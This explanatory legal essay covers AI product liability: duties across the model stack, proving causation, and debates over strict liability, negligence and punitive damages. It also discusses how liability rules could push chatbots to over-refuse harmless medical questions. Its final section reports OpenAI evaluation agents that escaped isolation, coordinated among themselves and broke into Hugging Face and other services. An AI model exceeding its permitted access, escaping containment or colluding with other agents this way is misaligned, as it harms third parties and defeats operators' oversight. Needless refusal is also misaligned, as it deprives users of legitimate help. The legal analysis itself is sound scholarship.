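The perfection tax depends on treating the developer's goal for a system as the system's design. A court could instead treat the trained system, including the error rate its developer measured, as the design, which would remove most of the tax without changing the legal test. The consumer expectations standard also fits poorly when the injured person is a bystander who never saw a warning.

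### Dividing duties across the system stack

Geistfeld says AI products are more layered than ordinary products, which pass from the parts supplier to the manufacturer, the warehouse and the shop. The whole AI product runs on a foundation model, and other companies build on that model by fine-tuning it (training it further on specialised data), adding safeguards and making the application that people use. These layers form the system stack. The Reporters first locate each company in the stack and then ask which risks it could control from that position.

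The foundation model's developer has primary responsibility for the data used in basic training, because only the developer chooses it and companies in the layers above cannot correct that choice. A company that fine-tunes the model for law firms or banks is responsible for the data it adds. When a laboratory builds a model and other companies deploy it, monitoring often falls to those companies, because they are the ones who can see whether customers are misusing it. A laboratory that also runs its own chatbot would have the duties of several layers at once.

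Michael Celone and five co-authors argue, in their abstract on Legal Theory Blog, that companies document too little because investigating an incident produces evidence that claimants can use against them. A firm duty to monitor could counter this if courts treated missing records as a sign of carelessness.

Products liability law already has a rule for companies that supply parts, and Conway applied it to Google in *Garcia*. The maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially took part in building the component into the product and that integration caused the defect. The mother alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and helped integrate its models, and Conway let the claim proceed.

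A company that supplies a sound model and stays out of the integration is not liable under the rule. Goldman's worry that any company that supplies a model could now be strictly liable for whatever others build with it therefore goes too far, but it has some basis. Conway also counted Google's cloud services and specialised chips as evidence of its involvement, and some other model developers supply computing power to their customers too.

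Some bills divide responsibility more bluntly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), introduced in February, would make a deployer liable as a developer if it made a "material and substantial change" to the product, as would the AI LEAD Act. A company that fine-tuned a model might have to pay for flaws in the original training that it could not fix.

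The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would impose joint and several liability across the AI value chain. An injured person could collect the full damages from any one of the liable companies, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. This would help a claimant when one of those companies is bankrupt or abroad. The rule is compatible with the Reporters' approach, because a court can first decide which companies failed in their own duties and then let the claimant collect from any of those companies.

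### Foreseeing what an unpredictable system will do

In negligence law, a company has to guard against the risks it could reasonably foresee. Geistfeld argues that AI developers can meet this standard even though they often cannot predict what a system will do in a particular case. A developer knows, or should know, the general categories of risk from how its system generally performs, and its duties follow from those categories.

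For example, he says a developer that trains a tumour detector only on white men can foresee that it will do badly on everyone else. A developer that releases a chatbot without a filter can foresee that somebody will ask it how to build a bioweapon. He accepts that some AI behaviour will surprise everyone, but says this is also true of humans.

Conway reasoned similarly in *Garcia*. She held that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app to the public created a foreseeable risk that they could control. According to Yao, California's AB 316 prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

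Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes the risk. A developer can foresee that its chatbot will sometimes write something harmful, but not the exact sentence a particular user will read. Courts face the same choice in ordinary accident cases, where they usually ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable. Even under a broad description, the developer only has to take reasonable precautions, so it is not liable for every harm.

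Yao accepts that general foreseeability can establish a duty of care, but argues that it cannot divide fault when several parties contributed to the harm. Yao would have courts read the interaction logs to find where the system departed from what the user had authorised. The system stack partly answers this objection by separating one company's duties from another's. It does not yet separate a company's fault from its customer's, because the Reporters have put off addressing users' liability. That issue arises in the Florida State suits, where, according to Law360, OpenAI argues that a chatbot's provider is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime.

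### An illustration: a hospital's diagnostic tool

The following hypothetical does not come from the drafts. A laboratory develops a foundation model that can interpret images. A medical software firm fine-tunes it on lung scans and sells the result to a hospital, whose doctors use it to look for tumours. The tool misses a tumour, and the patient starts treatment months late.

- **The laboratory** is responsible for the basic training data. If its tests showed that the model reads faint images poorly, it should have told the software firm.
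- **The software firm** is responsible for the scans it added. If nearly all of them came from men and the patient is a woman, the fault probably lies here. The firm should also have tested the finished tool, told the hospital which patients it suits, and built in a safeguard that sends unclear scans to a radiologist.
- **The hospital** is responsible for how it uses the tool. It should not switch off the safeguard to save time, or use the tool on children if the firm tested it only on adults.

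Both the firm and the hospital are responsible for monitoring, because they have different information. The hospital learns of a miss when the patient comes back ill. If the firm collects reports from all its customers, it can spot a pattern that would look like bad luck at any one hospital.

The first round of drafting may not cover the hospital's duties. The hospital did not distribute the tool, so the Reporters might class it as a user. The patient could still sue the hospital today under ordinary medical malpractice law.

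### Proving that carelessness caused the harm

If the software firm was careless with its training scans, the patient must also prove that the carelessness caused the tool to miss the tumour, since even a careful firm's tool would miss some tumours.

Suppose a carefully built tool misses 3 tumours in every 100, and a careless firm's tool misses 5. Carelessness then accounts for 2 of the 5 misses, but nobody can tell which two, so the probability that it caused any one patient's miss is 40%. A civil court requires proof that something is more likely than not (above 50%), so all five patients lose and the firm pays nothing.

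If a careful tool would miss 3 tumours and the careless one misses 8, carelessness accounts for 5 of the 8, or 62.5%. Because that is more than half, all eight patients can win on this point, and the firm may have to pay for three misses that would have happened anyway. In general, if a careful tool misses *b* tumours and the careless one misses *m*, the share due to carelessness is (*m* − *b*)/*m*, which is more than half only when *m* is more than twice *b*. A firm could therefore let its error rate rise to double that of a careful tool without paying anybody, and the higher the careful tool's error rate, the more extra misses this allows.

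Courts have faced this problem in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals, which Geistfeld considers the closest analogy. Researchers may find that a drug gives 3% of patients a side effect, or that a chemical raises the risk of cancer, but not be able to explain why one person fell ill and another did not. Some courts have required evidence that the exposure more than doubled the risk, the same threshold as in the tumour example.

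Medical malpractice law offers another approach. Suppose a late diagnosis cuts a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 10%, and the patient dies. The family cannot prove that prompt treatment would probably have saved the patient, because the chance was already below half. Some states still let the family recover for the lost chance, often 30% of the full damages in this case.

The same idea would work for the misses. If the firm paid each of the five patients 40% of their damages, it would pay the equivalent of two full awards (assuming similar injuries), one for each miss its carelessness caused. But courts have mostly confined lost-chance claims to medical malpractice, so without a change in the law, the hospital might have to pay for a lost chance while the software firm did not.

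Geistfeld said the Reporters had not yet gone deeply into causation, and he expects it to be among the hardest and most contentious parts of the project. He warned that if no injured person can ever prove causation, the company has no duty of care in any real sense. The injured person would have "a right without a remedy", which he says is a problem under several state constitutions. But he doesn't want to excuse claimants from proving causation just because it is difficult.

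AI cases may sometimes allow better evidence than drug cases do. Nobody can see what would have happened to a patient without the drug, but a hospital can keep the scan, and an expert can run a carefully trained version of the tool on it. If that version finds the tumour, the patient has evidence about their own case and no longer depends on the 40% figure. That figure assumes the careful tool would have missed three of the same five patients. If it would instead have missed three patients outside that group, carelessness caused all five misses. Building the careful version would be expensive, and the two sides would argue about what a careful firm would have built.

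## Whether AI companies should pay without proof of fault

In the tumour example, five patients lose because none can show that the software firm's carelessness caused the tool's mistake. Under strict liability, all five would win by proving that the tool missed the tumour and that the delay harmed them. They would not have to prove that a careful firm's tool would have done better. Supporters of strict liability think the firm should pay for all five misses, even though a careful firm's tool would have missed three. The two drafters, writing for themselves and not for the ALI, mostly disagree.

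Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. But experts say American law may not cover AI agents that go rogue.

### The case for strict liability

Developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, so a victim has little chance of finding the mistake behind it. Many tort scholars conclude that people injured by AI will ordinarily be unable to prove negligence or a defect. They therefore favour strict enterprise liability, which makes a business pay for all the injuries its activity causes. The business then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents, including precautions that no court would have thought of. Its insurer compensates the victims, and its customers share the cost through prices.

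Some risk also remains no matter how careful the company is, and under negligence the victims bear the resulting losses. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the danger that AI agents pose to third parties.

An English judge gave the moral version of the argument in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a traction engine burned a farmer's hay. He wrote that if the engine could not earn enough to pay for the damage it did, it "ought to be suppressed".

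### Treating advanced AI like dynamite

Courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which older cases call ultrahazardous. Under the ALI's third Restatement, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that the most capable models fit this description. Their makers say they are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that safeguards will always be imperfect. Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, concludes that advanced AI poses a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. His rule might let a victim collect the full damages from either the company hosting a model or the person using it. Judges and juries would no longer have to study the latest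 research to decide what reasonable care requires. He accepts that the doctrine has traditionally covered bodily injury and property damage, not stolen data or financial loss, but thinks courts or state legislatures could extend it to those harms.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a narrower statute that would make the developers of the most powerful models strictly liable only for catastrophes, such as mass deaths from a bioweapon built with a model's help.

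Ramakrishnan sees several obstacles to this approach in court. Judges have applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, but generally not to those who sell them. They have reasoned, for example, that the danger of a gun comes from its misuse, not its sale. The doctrine also excludes activities in common use, which is a problem because dangerous capabilities will become more common as more developers catch up. The AI project faces both problems because the Reporters reason from the third Restatement.

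A legislature could ignore them, but it would still have to define the dangerous capabilities. A model that can attack a power grid on its own presumably qualifies. Ramakrishnan asks whether a model that can find flaws in sophisticated code would too, or one that can find them only in simple code. He thinks the sensible way to draw the line is to weigh each model's risks against the reasons for releasing it, as negligence law already does.

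### Weil's proposals

The law professor Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for changes to the law that would make AI companies legally responsible for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks. In other work, he argues that negligence is inadequate. Courts in negligence cases ask whether the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution. If a model causes harm through behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, Weil argues, no such precaution existed, and the developer is not held liable for deciding to build it.

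Strict liability would not deal with the largest risks either, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Weil points out in his Noema essay that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the developer, the developer has no financial reason to care whether it gets bigger. He therefore proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. The company would then pay for both the harm it did and the uninsurable risk it took. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, but Weil argues in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that they should be available for such risks even in cases of ordinary negligence or strict liability.

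Hypothetical figures show how large these awards might have to be. Suppose each release of a certain kind of model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe, an average cost of $1 billion per release. Suppose also that one release in ten causes a minor accident with $10 million of damage. To charge developers the full $1 billion through those accidents, courts would have to add $10 billion to each award, a thousand times the compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would satisfy the constitution. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples, but this would be an extreme case. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

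The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and expanded punitive damages for catastrophic risks. It also suggests considering lighter rules for technologies that prove safer than what they replace, as self-driving cars may.

### Logue's compensation scheme

Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes replacing lawsuits over physical injuries from AI with a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation. Manufacturers and deployers would pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of their AI systems, including self-driving cars, medical AI and robots. Administrators would decide claims and pay them according to a fixed schedule covering both financial losses and suffering. The scheme would preempt state tort claims for the same injuries.

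Logue thinks that enterprise liability is justified only when three conditions hold:

- The business can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else who would respond to the incentive.
- Consumers do not respond to incentives to avoid the risk. They misjudge it, and their health and disability insurers charge the same premium whether or not they use risky AI products.
- The risk that remains is insurable, because accidents happen to different people at different times and do not all strike at once.

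Financial advice fails the last condition. When markets crash, everybody's investments fall together, and an AI company that had to cover those losses would be insuring its customers against the market. Logue would leave financial and legal AI to existing law, with a heightened duty of care, duties of loyalty, and strict liability for failures such as carrying out an instruction wrongly.

The same condition is also a problem for extreme physical harm. A pandemic started using an AI model would injure millions of people at once, and no insurer could spread that cost. Logue's reasoning therefore supports a no-fault scheme for ordinary accidents better than for the catastrophes that worry Weil.

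### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that AI companies would have to pay all the costs of their models without receiving all the benefits, so they would hold back things that are useful on balance. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. A developer that must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm will train the model to refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

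Weil would deal with unrewarded benefits through government subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the choice in the medicine example, because the developer would receive the same money either way and could still avoid the liability by having the model refuse. A subsidy for each useful answer would solve this, but governments are unlikely to be able to run one.

He also rejects Weil's claim that negligence law cannot cover the decision to release a model. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 case about a cricket ball hit out of a ground, a British judge said that cricket should not be played in a place where it creates a substantial risk to others. A developer that said it could neither predict nor prevent its model's behaviour would invite the jury to ask why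 it released the model. In the cases Ramakrishnan found, no developer had tried this defence, and all said that they had taken reasonable precautions.

More surprisingly, he thinks negligence handles bankruptcy better than strict liability does. He imagines a developer worth $5 billion that could cause a disaster doing $200 billion of damage, and that can choose among increasingly expensive safety regimes. Because the developer cannot lose more than $5 billion, a 1% chance of disaster costs the developer $50 million on average, but costs the public $2 billion. His figures imply the following costs under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

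| Safety regime | Cost of regime | Chance of disaster | Developer's average loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 50 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 5 | 205 |

The developer chooses the basic regime. Under negligence, if a court would not hold a developer liable when it had the advanced regime, the developer would pay $50 million for that regime and no damages, making it the cheapest choice.

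Ramakrishnan's figures don't support his claim that negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime. Even if courts required that regime, keeping the basic one and risking a lawsuit would cost the developer $60 million instead of $200 million. The public would be worse off, because moving from the advanced regime to the comprehensive one costs $150 million and prevents an average of $800 million in damage. For disasters on this scale, neither negligence nor strict liability is enough without some control before release.

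Ramakrishnan also reaches that conclusion, but by a different argument. Liability of any kind gives companies a reason not to look for evidence of danger, since claimants can use what they find. He thinks strict liability makes this worse. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, a victim of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used, whereas the developer would have logs if the model ran on its own servers. The developer therefore gains under either rule by making the model downloadable, but under negligence a court may count that choice against it. He therefore wants regulators or neutral experts to check that developers investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

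The other qualifications concern gaps in negligence law, which gives little protection against purely financial or emotional harm. Someone defrauded by a badly tested AI sales agent might therefore have no claim against its developer. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

### Geistfeld's insurance argument

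Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict enterprise liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Many accident victims already have health or other insurance that pays for their injuries. When the company is also liable, its insurer covers losses that the victim's own insurer has already covered, and the company raises its prices to pay for this second layer of insurance. Strict liability would greatly increase the number of claims, and so the amount of double cover. Even if it made products safer, customers would lose overall if the extra insurance cost them more than the added safety was worth.

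Suppose a household robot has a million owners and injures 100 of them a year, each with $50,000 in medical bills that health insurance pays. If 20 can prove fault, compensating them for those bills adds $1 to the yearly cost of each robot. Under strict liability, all 100 can claim, which adds $5. The owners gain from the change only if it prevents enough injuries to be worth the extra $4 to them.

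Owners as a group get some of that $4 back if an injured owner keeps both payments. Health insurers can often instead reclaim what they paid from a patient's damages, which should lower premiums in time. The certain loss is the cost of running two insurance systems and the lawsuits between them, so Geistfeld's conclusion depends on the size of that cost and how much of the reclaimed money reaches policyholders.

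The argument also assumes that victims have insurance. It is strongest for medical bills and weaker for lost earnings, which fewer people insure, and it does not apply to people with no insurance. It also does not fit a catastrophe, in which claims would far exceed the company's money and insurance. Unlike the robot's owner, a bystander gains protection without paying the higher price.

Logue draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He argues that because health insurers do not charge more to people who use risky AI products, no one will have a reason to reduce the cost unless the company bears it. His scheme might also avoid some of the duplication. Health policies commonly exclude injuries at work because workers' compensation pays for them, and Congress could make an AI scheme the first payer in the same way.

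In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries that companies will be unable to buy insurance will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing liability policies already cover some AI losses without mentioning AI, and Abraham and Sharkey expect dedicated AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, from a small business to a $16.6 billion one in the United States. If they are right, Ramakrishnan's concern that developers could not insure against every possible misuse of a general-purpose model is somewhat weaker. Their prediction does not answer Geistfeld's argument, since insurance can be easy to buy and still duplicate coverage that victims already have.

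### Judging an AI agent like a person

Geistfeld argues that fault can be proved even when an AI system is opaque. When an AI agent takes over a person's job, a court can ask whether it behaved as a reasonable person would have in the same situation. Jurors judge human drivers this way without examining their brains. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that a court can examine a developer's testing, release decisions and accident rates without understanding the model's inner workings.

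But he raises doubts about measuring AI against people when he criticises proposals to hold developers liable for their models' "negligence". If nearly all doctors come to rely on one diagnostic model, comparing its error rate with theirs means comparing the model with itself. For a general assistant that runs a whole house and accidentally burns it down, there may be no comparable human job. The model may also behave reasonably when its developer did not, as when it gives a user deadly advice about mushrooms from a database that the developer failed to check.

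Geistfeld favours targeted strict liability for some other cases. In his July 2026 article on section 402A, he traces the loss of its consumer expectations test to a common assumption that the ALI wrote the section to deal with manufacturing defects. That assumption made the test look redundant, and the later products liability Restatement in effect discarded it. Restoring the test would let a person injured by a malfunctioning AI product recover without proving carelessness, and would avoid the perfection tax.

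Ramakrishnan would handle malfunctions within negligence. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, the jury could infer from that behaviour alone that the developer was careless, and the family would not need an expert witness. The developer could still try to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan is also open to strict liability for such flagrant malfunctions, so the two drafters disagree less than their labels suggest, and in most of these cases the same people would win under either approach.

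They differ more over people who never used the product. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the maker of the fertiliser used in the bomb, partly because the fertiliser was no more dangerous than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan cites the case as a warning about the consumer expectations test, which took no account of what the people in the building expected.

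### Disagreements of fact and of fairness

Better evidence could settle some of this dispute. The opacity argument is much weaker if most people hurt by careless AI companies can prove the carelessness. The early suicide cases suggest that they may be able to. In one, Ramakrishnan notes, a teenager's family alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. That is only an allegation, and the cases that reach court are likely to be those with the best evidence. A count of injured people who never sued would be more informative. Insurers' records could show how much cover is duplicated and at what cost.

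Such records cannot settle who should bear the loss when nobody was careless. Supporters of strict liability say that the company chose to create the risk and profits from it. Ramakrishnan answers that making the company pay may deprive other people of a useful tool, and he thinks it is acceptable for the law to refuse some victims compensation for that reason. But he would not make a claimant with a strong case bear extra costs merely so that the lawsuit reveals useful information. A patient whose tumour went unnoticed may see little difference, since in both cases an injured person gives something up for the public's benefit. Ramakrishnan says that tort law and ordinary moral thought are "deeply torn" about when fault should matter, and he bases most of his argument on incentives instead.

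### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had been communicating with one another and that about 700 joined the attack. Porcaro, writing that month, noted that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible and that the agents had breached several other services. The data the agents were known to have taken by then was fairly harmless, mainly answers to a test of hacking skill.

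Suppose Hugging Face sued for the cost of investigating the attack and securing its systems. Under negligence, it would have to prove that OpenAI failed to isolate or monitor the agents properly. That looks feasible, given how long the attack went unnoticed, and causation would be fairly simple to prove because properly isolated agents could not have reached Hugging Face. Recovering this type of loss would be harder. Ramakrishnan discusses a model that repeatedly enters a company's database and destroys nothing, but leaves the company to pay for its own protection. He concludes that tort law currently offers no remedy, citing a 2003 California decision that unwanted emails sent through Intel's computers were not a tort because they did not damage the system. He suggests that courts could create a duty of care based on the federal computer crime statute.

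Products liability would not apply here, even if every AI model counted as a product. It covers products that a company sells or distributes, and OpenAI was running these agents itself. Geistfeld's reading of section 402A has the same limit.

If testing such agents were an abnormally dangerous activity, Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness. The usual exemption for sellers would not protect OpenAI, because it was using the agents, not selling them. But the doctrine requires a risk of physical harm that remains even with reasonable care, and Porcaro says OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. His leading example may therefore show only that OpenAI was careless. Logue's scheme would not apply without a physical injury. Weil's proposal for punitive damages suits a near miss like this one, but Hugging Face would first need a harm that a court could compensate.

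The third Restatement defines property damage as physical impairment of land, buildings or tangible belongings. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so data theft almost certainly falls outside the ALI project. Whether deleting data counts as property damage is less clear. In insurance disputes, a federal court in Arizona held in 2000 that the loss of a computer's data and functions was physical damage, but a federal appeals court held in 2003 that data and software were not tangible property.

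On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). A state acting to protect the public might not face the same limits as a company seeking damages. If the agents had instead shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient had died, the ALI project would cover the death, and the family could sue OpenAI for negligence under existing law.
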